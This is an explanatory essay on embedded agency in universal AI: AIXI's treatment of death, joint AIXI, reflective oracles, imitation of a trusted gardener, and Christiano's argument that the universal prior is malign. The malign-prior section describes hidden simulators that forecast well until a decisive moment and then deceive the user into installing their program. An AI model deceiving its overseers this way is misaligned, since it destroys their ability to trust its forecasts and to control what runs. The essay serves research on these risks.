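Bensinger uses the term "bridge hypotheses" for statements that link an agent's computations to physical things. He wants an agent to assign probabilities to them and to prefer simple worlds that contain something like itself over simple sources of its sense data. He admits that this proposal is informal and that a worked-out version might have worse flaws. His claim that AIXI has one fixed bridge hypothesis and no beliefs about others seems too strong, because the two programs above work like rival bridge hypotheses.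 AIXI can't get evidence favoring one over the other until the hose has burst.

### Missing probability as death

According to the dialogue, AIXI implicitly knows that death is impossible. This is not quite right, because programs that stop printing leave the probabilities of the next percepts short of one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose to read the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. For a history h, an action a and an environment ν, it is

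L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

A semimeasure can assign the possible next percepts a total probability below 1, and the shortfall can be interpreted as the probability that no percept arrives. A policy needs a percept before it can choose the next action, so if none arrives, the agent never acts again. "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that every policy keeps the same value if this kind of death is replaced by a death state, in which the environment repeats one special percept forever with a reward of 0. An agent that plans with semimeasures therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even though nobody specified that reward.

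Whether a reward of zero is high or low depends on the other rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example that fits the greenhouse. Opening one valve earns a reward of 1 and is safe. Opening both earns 2, but half the time the hose bursts and no percept or reward arrives in that hour or any later one. Rewards in hour t are weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always opening one valve is worth 1, and always opening both is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + …) = ⅔, so the robot opens only one valve.

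The owner now subtracts a constant c from every reward. With ordinary probabilities, every policy would lose the same amount, so the robot's choices would stay the same. Here the subtraction stops when the robot dies, so the risky policy loses only a third as much as the safe one.

| Subtracted from each reward | Always one valve: 1 − c | Always both valves: (2 − c)/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
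| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.33 |

When c exceeds 0.5, the robot prefers to risk the burst, even though all the rewards are still positive. Martin and colleagues prove the two extreme cases for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that means certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, since the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of making itself more capable. They add that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that a safe way for it to end itself would be hard to design. A designer who wants to avoid both effects can add an explicit death state to the model and choose its reward.

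Survival also changes what AIXI believes. One hypothesis might say that every hour carries a 10 percent risk of death, while another says that the robot is safe and otherwise predicts the same percepts in the same proportions. Each hour the robot survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one by 0.9, so after a day they are at 8 percent of their starting value. Nothing can raise these odds, because the only evidence for the risk would be the robot's own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death under the actions it actually takes goes to zero, whatever the true risk is. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and surviving a day does give a robot some reason to think its greenhouse is safe. But among robots in a risky greenhouse, the few that survive longest become the most confident that it is safe.

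The result doesn't extend to actions that AIXI avoids. If one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, AIXI always takes the safe one. It therefore learns nothing about the cliff, and its expectation that jumping would be bad doesn't change.

These theorems correct the dialogue on a detail and support its main argument. AIXI does give death some probability from the start, but the longer it lives, the less probability it gives to dying from the things it does every day. Moreover, the shortfall comes from programs that stall, and their stalling has no connection to water on a circuit board.

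### The same gap as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. The sum includes programs that stall because no algorithm can sort them out beforehand. On their alternative reading, a program that has stalled has only stopped predicting. The percepts continue, and the missing probability belongs to some continuation, but nobody knows which. A semimeasure then stands for a whole set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which hands out the missing share in a different way. To compare policies, the agent can use the lowest expected utility in the set. For a utility u that is never negative, this equals the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up:

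∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upward

It adds up, over all levels b, the probability that the utility is guaranteed to reach b. The missing share counts toward a level only if every possible continuation reaches that level.

Suppose a way of watering has a 0.5 probability of leading to a future with utility 0.9 and a 0.3 probability of leading to one with utility 0.2. The remaining 0.2 of probability is missing, and the worst possible continuation has utility 0.1.

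| What happens to the missing 0.2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| It goes to the worst continuation | 0.53 |
| The robot dies, with utility 0 | 0.51 |
| The robot dies, with utility 0.6 because the plants outlive it | 0.63 |
| The designer drops it and rescales the rest | 0.64 |

If the gap means death, the designer has to decide what value to give a history that ends early, and the third row shows that zero isn't always the natural choice. An owner who cares about tomatoes might not mind losing the robot in the last week before harvest.

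When rewards can be zero but never negative, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the pessimistic value then equals the standard one. In the two-valve example the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 an hour. This raises the value of always opening both valves from ⅔ to 4/3, which is more than the 1 from opening a single valve, so the robot takes the risk. With the pessimistic value, it no longer matters whether the owner subtracts a constant from the rewards, because that also lowers the worst continuation. This removes the odd dependence on the range of the rewards, but in this example it also removes the robot's reason to keep its computer dry.

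Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and that one could instead look for a principled way to rescale the probabilities. The specification "AIXI with utility u" is therefore incomplete until someone chooses one of these rules.

### Soares's two problems

Both readings keep the loop and reinterpret its gaps. Soares asks what problem a physical agent faces to begin with. He starts from Solomonoff's problem, which he writes as a score for a predictor A:

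SI(A) = Σ 2^(−⟨M⟩) · S(M, A), summed over all Turing machines M

Here ⟨M⟩ is the length of M in bits, and S(M, A) is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that A gave to the bits M printed. Hutter's problem has the same form, with the total reward R(M, A) in place of S(M, A). Solomonoff induction and AIXI are idealized solutions to these two problems. Soares wants a counterpart of each problem for an agent inside its universe. In the first, the agent must infer from sense data a universe that contains and computes the agent. In the second, it must achieve goals in that universe. He has no formula for either, but he describes what is missing from each part of the score.

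The sum should include only Turing machines that contain the robot's program, A, because almost all of them don't. But nobody has a good definition of what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm. With a strange enough decoding rule, one could find A in any large memory. The set should also include the actual universe, whose physics may differ from what we now believe, just as it differed from what scientists believed when they thought the world was Newtonian.

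Scoring is no easier, because it is unclear whether the robot should get credit for building a better sensor, or for making the greenhouse easier to predict, for instance by taping over the camera. This issue doesn't arise in Solomonoff's problem because the predictor can't affect the world. The weights also have to favor simple worlds, which requires a measure of simplicity for possible universes, however those are defined.

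Solomonoff's own solution doesn't carry over, because it requires the inductor to be larger than the world it predicts. Suppose a smaller inductor considers only programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps per turn. Running them all takes more than t steps per turn, so any world that computes the inductor also exceeds the limit. The true world is then not among its hypotheses, and it gives probability zero to its own existence. Soares concludes that an embedded agent needs reasonable beliefs about computations it can't carry out. In 2015, he saw no satisfactory theory of such beliefs. The same problem arises when the robot judges what a faster processor would be worth, because it must form an opinion about choices it is too slow to compute.

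His example for the second problem is the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but to find X the agent has to reverse a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computing. A thermometer in the box destroys everything if the agent gets too hot. No environment in Hutter's problem matches this game, because an environment program receives only the action. Two agents that output X get the same percept, even if one overheated and the other stayed cool.

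A commenter on Soares's announcement of the paper asked whether heat sensors on the computer would solve this by making the agent's own state part of its observations. The sensors would help, because the robot could learn that some hours of planning end in high readings. But AIXI would still evaluate X as if the symbol could appear without the computation that produces it.

AIXI's formula takes the action as an input, so one can try each possible action. When the world computes the robot, the action is no longer a separate input. A deterministic robot in a deterministic world will output one particular action, so a specification has to define what "if the robot opened the left valve" means even when the robot will do something else.

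### An agent that the world computes

Three years earlier, Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had written down a formula for an agent of this kind. They get there in two steps. In the first, the agent's program and memory lie in the environment. At each step the current policy produces an action and a proposal for the next policy, and the environment returns an observation and the policy that will actually run. A machine outside the world still does the agent's computing. In the second step the environment does that too:

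π* = arg max V(π₁), over all π₁ of at most l̃ bits

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over πₜ

In the greenhouse example, π₁ is the content of the robot's disk when the owner first switches the robot on, and l̃ is the size of the disk. Each later πₜ is what that part of the world contains at time t. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each next state, γₜ is the discount weight, and u is the utility.

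AIXI's formula has a maximum for every cycle, while this one has a single maximum, over π₁, the starting content of the disk. The people who write π₁ make the only choice, and the world computes everything after that. The formula treats a burst hose, a new processor and a stray magnet the same way, as events that can make πₜ differ from πₜ₋₁. It also needs no limit on computing time, because the world determines how much computing gets done.

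Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a certain pattern, its "heart". The utility is 1 for every step in which the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy it, so the best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. If the square is large enough, lasting longest may require learning and dodging gliders, although the formula has no term for either. The heart may also drift away from the original cells, and there may no longer be a clear boundary between the agent and its surroundings.

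An environment with access to an agent's code can base rewards on that code. For any agent that seeks reward, some environment gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment.

The formula leaves ρ and u to the designer, and specifying them is most of the difficulty. Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal distribution biased by everything we know about the real world for ρ. Soares objects that ρ then already expresses our beliefs about the environment, so the formula tells us little about how an agent inside the world should form its own. If the goal involves tomatoes, the utility function u has to identify them in a sequence of memory states. Orseau and Ring also list questions that their framework lets us ask but doesn't answer, such as which part of the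 computation is the agent, where it ends, and what it means for it to die. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

It has an unusual merit as a specification, though, because it defines which file the owner should install, and that is the only decision she has to make. It doesn't describe how the program in that file would think. Fallenstein and Soares, in a working paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), show that this thinking can go wrong when the program reasons about its own successors. In one model based on formal logic, a naive approach allows an agent to put off an important task forever. Each day's version of the robot can leave the watering to the next day's version, which it trusts to get the job done.

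### One distribution for actions and percepts

A smaller change to AIXI is to use the same programs to model both the actions and the percepts. People had usually assumed, without proof, that this variant fails. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter define it exactly and call it joint AIXI. It applies the universal mixture to the single string a₁e₁a₂e₂… and predicts the next percept by ordinary conditioning on everything before it, including the agent's latest action. It then plans as AIXI does, by alternating sums over percepts and maxima over actions.

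Joint AIXI removes the double bar from AIXI's prior, so actions count as evidence again. A program that predicted the robot's actions well gains weight, even if it predicts percepts no better than other programs do. Unlike AIXI, joint AIXI can also believe that its actions will turn into noise after a burst. But this belief has little effect on its plans, because they still assume that the robot will be able to choose the best action at every future step.

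The actual sequence of actions comes from a process that no computer can run, so it matches none of the programs in the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about this sequence, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Several of their results carry over from work by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in 2011.

- Theorem 6 concerns binary strings in which every second bit copies the one before it. For at least one such string, the universal mixture's probability for the copied bit never settles at 1.
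- Theorem 7 turns this into an environment. Imagine a lamp that is on exactly when the robot has just opened a valve. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the lamp's whole behavior sinks to zero, which means that its total log loss grows without limit.
- Theorem 8 follows at once. AIXI's own prior always gives the lamp at least a fixed positive probability, so the joint model does not dominate it. That AIXI's prior fails to dominate the joint model in turn is only a conjecture.
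- Theorem 10 is the surprise. If one rescales the mixture at every step so that the probabilities add up to one, it does learn the copied bits. The same holds for any bits that a program can compute from the preceding ones, at positions that a program can recognize, whatever the adversary does with the rest.
- Theorem 11 applies this to agents. With rescaling, the joint model learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, for any sequence of actions, as long as the percepts never end.

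Theorems 6 and 10 together show that, when the valve is open, the unscaled model withholds probability from the right percept without assigning it to any other, so it does not come to expect a dark lamp. On Martin's reading of this missing probability, joint AIXI would keep assigning a noticeable probability to its own death whenever it touches the valve.

The common claim that a universal agent can't treat its own actions as part of the world is therefore not supported in general. The proven failure requires a sequence of actions that no program can generate, and nobody has shown that joint AIXI would produce one by following its own policy, so how it behaves when it chooses its own actions is an open question. Theorem 11 is a positive result, but it doesn't establish how fast the agent learns, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance, such as a greenhouse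 with a noisy sensor. They also describe a compromise that keeps only each joint hypothesis's predictions of percepts and judges the hypothesis on those alone. The resulting mixture dominates both AIXI's prior and the joint prior.

### Other agents, and copies

Suppose a second robot starts using the same water tank, and both robots run AIXI. Each is now part of the other's environment. But AIXI's prior contains only environments that programs can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's actions. Neither robot's prior therefore gives any weight to the true environment, and the error bound no longer applies. Agents with limited computing time have the same problem. An agent that considers every program that runs in one second per move needs far more than one second per move itself, so two such agents can't include each other in their hypotheses.

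In game theory, a prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. It is hard to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses of agents who are unsure which policies in the set the other players follow. Enlarging the set tends to produce new best responses outside it.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, solve this by using randomness in a controlled way. An oracle is an imagined device that programs can query to find out whether a program M outputs 1 with a probability above a given number p. M may itself use coin flips and query the oracle.

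- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, it answers no.
- In all other cases it may answer at random.

The third rule prevents paradoxes. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the rule allows a random answer in that case. A fixed-point theorem shows that a single oracle can meet the conditions for all programs at once.

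The two robots can use a reflective oracle to predict each other. Suppose the first earns a reward when both open the valve on the same side, and the second when they open opposite sides. No definite prediction can be correct, because the robot that loses would switch. With the oracle, each robot expects the same reward from either side, and the oracle breaks the tie at random. Each robot then opens each side half the time, which is the standard game-theoretic solution.

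In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor built a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. The oracle makes the agent's own policy one of these programs, so the agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs over the set. They also showed that agents using Thompson sampling come to play approximate equilibria in unknown environments, and that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underrated, but they see a serious limitation in that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself. There are also many reflective oracles, which can select different equilibria, and the agents have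 to consult the same one.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as about the environment. While AIXI assumes that all its later actions will be optimal, Self-AIXI predicts them from its earlier ones and picks the best current action given that prediction. Its theory requires the set of candidate policies to include an optimal one, but Catt and colleagues did not specify such a set. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor proved in 2025 that reflective oracles provide one.

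In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents have beliefs over universes, each of which is a single program that describes the agent and everything around it. The agent's actions are therefore evidence about other agents that resemble it. The paper derives this resemblance from the universal prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs. If a control program takes ten million bits, a universe with two copies of it can be described in almost ten million fewer bits than one with two unrelated programs of that size, so the prior gives more weight to universes whose agents have something in common.

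The difference shows when the owner copies the robot and each of the two robots can draw either a little water or a lot. If both draw a little, each earns 0.7. If both draw a lot, each earns 0.3. If they differ, the one that draws a lot earns 0.9 and the other earns 0.1. An agent that treats its twin's choice as fixed draws a lot, because that earns more whatever the twin does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the twin's expects the twin to match it with some probability q. Drawing a little is then worth 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q) and drawing a lot is worth 0.3q + 0.9(1 − q), so drawing a little is better when q is above ⅔. For an exact copy in the same situation, q is 1. The paper defines equilibria in which each agent responds best to its own beliefs, including beliefs about such similarities. It proves that its agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if their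 beliefs contain a grain of truth, and it uses reflective oracles to construct such beliefs.

Treating actions as evidence brings back the risk that a robot stops watering because watering suggests dry soil. The risk is probably small when the robot bases its choice on a moisture reading it has already seen, because the choice should add little evidence about the soil beyond that reading. The risk is greater when the robot can't observe what its decisions depend on.

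These agents handle the case of the copied robot better than the case of the wet one. They can predict how a copy will behave, although the theory doesn't settle whether the first robot should care about the copy's rewards. The wet robot remains a problem because a reflective oracle keeps answering questions no matter how much water reaches the shelf.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy connects embedded agency with non-realizability, where the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. A robot smaller than its greenhouse is always in that situation. Her general theory, infra-Bayesianism, therefore lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The agent plans for the worst distribution in the set, much like the pessimistic rule for missing probability.

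Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the physicalist version in late 2021, and AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) explains it. A hypothesis in this theory describes the physical world and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own. The theory uses both to derive which programs the world is running. The robot has no fixed input and output channels. It exists wherever the world runs its program, which may be on the shelf, in a copy across the greenhouse, or nowhere after a burst.

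In this theory, an agent's utility depends on which computations the world runs, and running one more can never lower it. This unusual limit on goals means that nothing that happens to anyone can count as worse than its not happening, which many people would reject. The greenhouse owner would also have to restate her wish for healthy tomatoes in terms of computations.

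## Using the predictor without giving it a goal

Nobody has yet written a goal for the robot that is both precise and known to be good. The universal prior and Bayes' rule don't need a goal, so the owner could use just those two. She would use the predictor to forecast what will happen, or what a gardener she trusts would do, and act on the forecast.

Suppose she asks the predictor for a forecast under each of the four valve settings. Each forecast gives the most probable images and moisture readings for the coming week. She compares the forecasts and sets the valves herself. Nobody has to define wet soil in a program, because she can recognize a healthy tomato plant. As in AIXI, the valve setting has to be an input to the predictor rather than evidence.

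This works for plans whose results she can judge from the forecast. If she had software search a billion watering schedules for the best-looking forecast, she would again be selecting for images that look good, as in the search that finds siren worlds.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI", a predictor that weighs theories about the world and is not an agent. The universal mixture is an extreme case, since it treats every program as a theory. Its guarantee, the error bound, assumes a computable world and doesn't cover what happens when people act on the forecasts.

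Jessica Taylor describes a more ambitious use in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. In this setup, a person will think about a question in a sealed room for a year and then type their conclusions into the predictor. If we ask the predictor today what the person will type, we get the results of a year's work at once.

### Imitating a trusted gardener

The owner can also have the robot do whatever the predictor expects the gardener to do. The difficulty is that one mistake can lead to situations the gardener never got into, such as a bed she would never have let dry out. Earlier theory avoided this by assuming an environment that restarts, like a learner driver who gets a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop that assumption. Their imitator chooses each action as follows:

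1. It keeps a weighted set of programs that might describe the gardener, and updates the weights only on actions she chose herself.
2. It selects the most probable programs. A program qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the more probable ones.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any selected program gives.
4. It acts with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the gardener to choose.

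Suppose two programs qualify:

| | Both shut | Left open | Right open | Both open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second program | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Robot acts alone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The probabilities in the bottom row add up to 0.7, so the robot asks the gardener with probability 0.3. It never opens both valves on its own, because one plausible account of the gardener gives that action zero probability.

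If the program that truly describes the gardener is among those selected, the probability that the robot takes an action without asking is never higher than the probability that she would take it. If the robot asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times hers. With θ at 1 percent each hour, no course of events over a day becomes more than about 1.27 times as probable as it would be with the gardener in charge. This assumes that the greenhouse and the gardener respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Cohen and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for an imitator that starts out knowing nothing about the gardener. Events that would be extremely improbable under her control stay improbable under the robot's, and the owner doesn't have to list the disasters she wants to avoid.

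The guarantee holds only if the gardener's program is in the set and α is well below the program's starting weight w. The probability that her program ever drops out of the selection is then at most α/w, which is 1 percent when w = 1/100 and α = 1/10,000.

The theorem that limits the number of questions is much weaker. It bounds the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and for these values and four actions the bound is about 10¹⁶. A robot that asked every hour for a trillion years would satisfy it. In a small simulation, an imitator with about half a million candidate programs learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked for help far less often than the bound allows, an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client left. Cohen and colleagues call the loose bound a weakness, and suggest letting the demonstrator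 do everything at first so that her program gains weight. They also concede that no program in a realistic set will match a person exactly.

### Doing what the gardener would have done

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) applies the universal mixture to complete histories, so each hypothesis is a program that generates both the valve settings and the readings. To act, the robot picks a program at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and applies the next valve setting that program generates.

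The robot updates the weights only on what it observes of the world, which includes the gardener's actions but not the robot's own. Suppose two equally probable programs make the same predictions about how the greenhouse responds, but the first opens the left valve 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. If the robot opened the left valve and counted that as evidence, the odds would shift to nine to one in favor of the first program, even though the robot had learned nothing new about the greenhouse.

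The robot can learn what to do in its own hours from the gardener's hours only if the two kinds of hour are alike. Ortega therefore assumes that a coin flip decides who sets the valves. The coin's bias may depend on the past, but the result must not depend on what the gardener is about to do, and the robot must choose without knowing whose turn it is. The robot's target is the setting the gardener would have chosen in its place.

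If the robot gets each turn with a constant probability ρ, the expected total divergence between its choices and the gardener's, measured by relative entropy, is at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times a constant that depends on the length of the true program. If the gardener always makes the same choice in a given situation, this also bounds the expected number of wrong settings. If a fair coin decides who gets each turn, and the program for the greenhouse and the gardener together is ten million bits long, the bound is about 6.9 million wrong settings, or 1,600 years of the robot's turns. The robot would probably do much better, because the bound covers everything the mixture has to learn, and most of that concerns camera images.

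The guarantee fails if the gardener takes over whenever she plans something unusual, because her hours are then a biased sample. It also fails if a lamp lights up when it is the robot's turn. Two programs could make the same predictions for every hour with the lamp off and different predictions for the hours with it on, and no evidence would ever show which program was right.

Ortega says these are not safety guarantees, because they limit how far the robot departs from its target, not the consequences of its actions. Leaving rewards out of the agent's definition also doesn't prevent it from pursuing goals, because it can learn any computable way of acting from examples, including maximizing a reward.

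### The argument that the universal prior is malign

The imitators and the forecaster all depend on the heavily weighted programs being right when it matters. Christiano has argued that they may not be, because some of these programs contain beings with reasons to mislead us. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* works through his argument, which has three premises:

1. Short programs can contain civilizations. The rules of the Game of Life fit into a few bytes, and simple rules can produce very complicated behavior. Evolution also needs only simple conditions, so intelligent beings might appear in many simple universes.
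2. Some of these beings could work out which predictions matter. If their physics is simple, they can infer that a short program computes their universe and that whatever it reads out carries weight in the universal prior. They can also look for universes in which someone uses that prior to make important decisions.
3. They could gain by predicting well until a decisive moment. They would simulate the other universe and send its data through the part of their own universe that the program reads out. Once the program had gained enough weight, they would send a false prediction that led people to do what they wanted.

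For example, the owner might use the predictor to decide which program to install on the robot, and the simulators might want her to install one of theirs.

We can compare the length of such a program with that of an honest one that simulates the robot's universe and reads out the camera's data. The following numbers are only illustrative:

| Bits needed for | Honest program | Program with simulators |
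|---|---|---|
| A simple universe with a civilization and a place to read its output | 0 | 128 |
| The laws and starting state of the robot's universe | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The camera's data within that universe | 2,350 | 100 |
| Total | 3,350 | 1,228 |

About 350 bits are enough to specify one cubic millimeter of the observable universe and one second of its history. The honest program needs perhaps another 2,000 bits to turn the voltages in a cable into an image.

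The simulators don't know in advance which universe the robot is in, so different versions of their civilization target different universes. Selecting a version that targets this one takes the same 1,000 bits. But within this universe, they consider only data that someone feeds into a universal predictor before an important decision. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ such streams of data, selecting one takes 100 bits. People call this reduction in bits the "anthropic update". It arises because the simulators take as given that someone is using a predictor, while the honest program has to locate the camera without that information.

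Both programs have reproduced every image so far, so their odds depend only on their lengths. The program with simulators is 2,122 bits shorter, so it has nearly all the weight. But if the honest program needed only 200 bits to find the camera's data, its total length would be 1,200 bits, and the odds would favor it by about 270 million to one.

In either case, the mixture's total log loss can exceed the honest program's by at most 3,350 bits. If the mixture gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand each time the simulators deceive us, each deception adds about 10 bits of loss, so there can be at most about 335 of them. A single deception may be enough for the simulators' purpose if it determines what the owner installs.

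### Testing the premises

The 128 bits in the table come from *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which gives a rough count of 16 bytes, including 8 for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square of cells. Some patterns of ten cells are known to grow forever, but nobody has shown that any pattern that fits in this square leads to intelligent life. The post gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the whole program. At 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the program with simulators would be far longer than the honest one in the table.

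The post also estimates some of the bits that simulators save by being selective. They might ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, because the others use a universal machine on which the simulators' own universe has a long description. They might also ignore all but one in a thousand decisions. Together these save only 30 to 40 bits, fewer than it takes to specify even the simplest civilization. For the argument to work, simulators must therefore save many more bits on locating the data. The post assumes that it takes about a million bytes to single out an important decision made with a particular version of the prior, which would make the bits needed to specify a civilization negligible. The author acknowledges that this estimate is partly circular.

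The simulators choose when to start deceiving, and their plan follows from the laws and starting state of their universe, so it adds nothing to the program's length. The objection that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to deceive must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly therefore fails here, though it holds for the greenhouse program that ignores the valves from the first of May.

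A better reply is that the simplest place for the program to read its output is a cell that it reads from the first moment, long before any civilization could control it. But the honest program has a similar problem, because the camera also appears late and in an awkward place. A short program can also specify a very late starting time. The strength of the reply depends on which program needs the longer description of where to read, and nobody has worked that out for any actual universe.

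The simulators also need a reason to run the simulation. To reproduce the camera's images, they must simulate the robot's universe accurately enough to get every noisy pixel right, and they might prefer to use that computing power for something they value in their own universe. One reply is that some universes have far more computing power than others, and that a single simulation could serve many attacks. The premise that the simulators have sufficient reason seems to me the hardest to assess, because it requires guessing the resources and wishes of beings we can never observe.

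If many civilizations tried to influence the same decision, their efforts might cancel out, or the one with the shortest program could dominate. A program ten bits shorter than its nearest rival has about a thousand times the weight. A hundred civilizations with equally short programs could avoid a conflict by each acting with a probability of 1 percent, which would give each a hundredth of the gain on average. They might also reach a compromise without any contact if each worked out what the others would accept.

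The owner could make herself harder to target by choosing her universal machine according to some precise detail of history. Simulators would then have to reproduce that detail before they knew which machine to target. Alternatively, everyone could refuse to base important decisions on the universal prior. That would leave simulators no important decisions to influence, but it would also mean abandoning the proposal.

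### Better reasoners and benign induction

A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the attack works on any AI that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason well about which civilizations are likely to exist. On this view, replacing Solomonoff induction's odd notion of simplicity with a more sensible one would not be enough to make the AI safe. The AI would still have to explain why it receives these particular observations, and "someone is simulating me" may be a shorter explanation than a description of a physical world plus the location of the camera that supplies the observations.

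A commenter replies that people don't act on arguments like this. Nobody would stab a relative because of a clever theory about simulations, and an AI could likewise stop and ask when an abstract argument conflicts with its ordinary motives. The reviewer answers that an AI that stops at every small conflict will never do anything, while one that ignores small conflicts will act on the simulation hypotheses, because they are much more probable by its own standards.

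Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator is a precise version of the commenter's suggestion. If the gardener's true program is among those selected, a program with simulators can only lower the probability of an action, which may make the robot ask more questions but can't make it do anything she wouldn't do. But if her program starts with a weight of 2⁻³³⁵⁰, as the honest program does in the table, α has to be even smaller, and the bound on the number of questions exceeds 2¹³⁰⁰⁰. A bound that large gives no practical guarantee that the robot will ever stop asking.

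The coin flip in Ortega's setting protects in a different way, because the simulators have to commit to a false action before they can tell whose turn it is. If the robot gets one turn in a hundred, the gardener's own action exposes them 99 times out of 100 before the robot can do any harm, but she still has to do 99 percent of the work.

Taylor looks for ways to make induction benign, and finds that each repair leads to another problem. One repair is to have the inductor make the anthropic update too, by starting from the assumption that it is a physical inductor somewhere in a universe. In the table, the honest program would then also need only 100 bits to find the camera's data, which would bring its total to 1,100 bits, and it would beat the program with simulators.

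Aliens in our own universe could respond by building their own inductors and feeding them the same greenhouse records, followed by bits the aliens chose. If they built 999 of these for every real one, an inductor with only those records as data would assign a probability of 0.999 to being one the aliens built. Ruling out simulations wouldn't help, because the aliens could build real planets with real greenhouses, which Taylor calls "zoos".

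One could give more weight to inductors whose decisions affect more of the universe, since a zoo planet presumably affects little. But the designer would have to know in advance which parts of the universe are important, and aliens could exploit any mistake, for example by giving their zoos control over a large, worthless region. Taylor is pessimistic about getting this right before one can do induction. A commenter argues that an agent with the correct utility function wouldn't need such a rule, because it would act as if it were the copy whose choices matter most, but concedes that this only moves the problem. An agent that learns its utility function by predicting a teacher is open to the same attack, and the proposal was originally meant to avoid writing down a utility function.

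### Limits on computing time

The usual penalty on running time is only logarithmic, so adding it to the prior might not exclude a program that simulates a civilization from its beginnings, even though such a program takes a very long time to run. Suppose the honest program in the table takes 10¹²⁰ steps and the one with simulators takes 10¹⁸⁰. The penalties are then about 400 and 600 bits, and the program with simulators is still more than 1,900 bits shorter. Describing the greenhouse directly would be much faster, but it might take ten million bits.

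A strict limit on steps would exclude both simulations of whole universes. Taylor still doubts that this would solve the problem, because a short, fast program could reason abstractly about what aliens would probably do, without simulating them. A commenter asks how such a program could know which bits the aliens send. The program probably couldn't know the exact bits, but a rough guess about what the aliens want might be enough to mislead us.

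Evan Hubinger raises a related worry about fast programs. A quick way to solve a task may be to search for a second program and run that, and a quick search may settle on one that is slower than necessary and has time to pursue something else. By contrast, Christiano thinks that neural networks are probably benign if every step of their computation needs its own learned parameters, because a long hidden calculation would then need too many of them.

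The argument shows that accurate past forecasts are weak evidence of safety. I don't think it shows that the universal prior would produce deceptive forecasts, and much of this debate depends on numbers that nobody can measure.

### An agent that cares about one room

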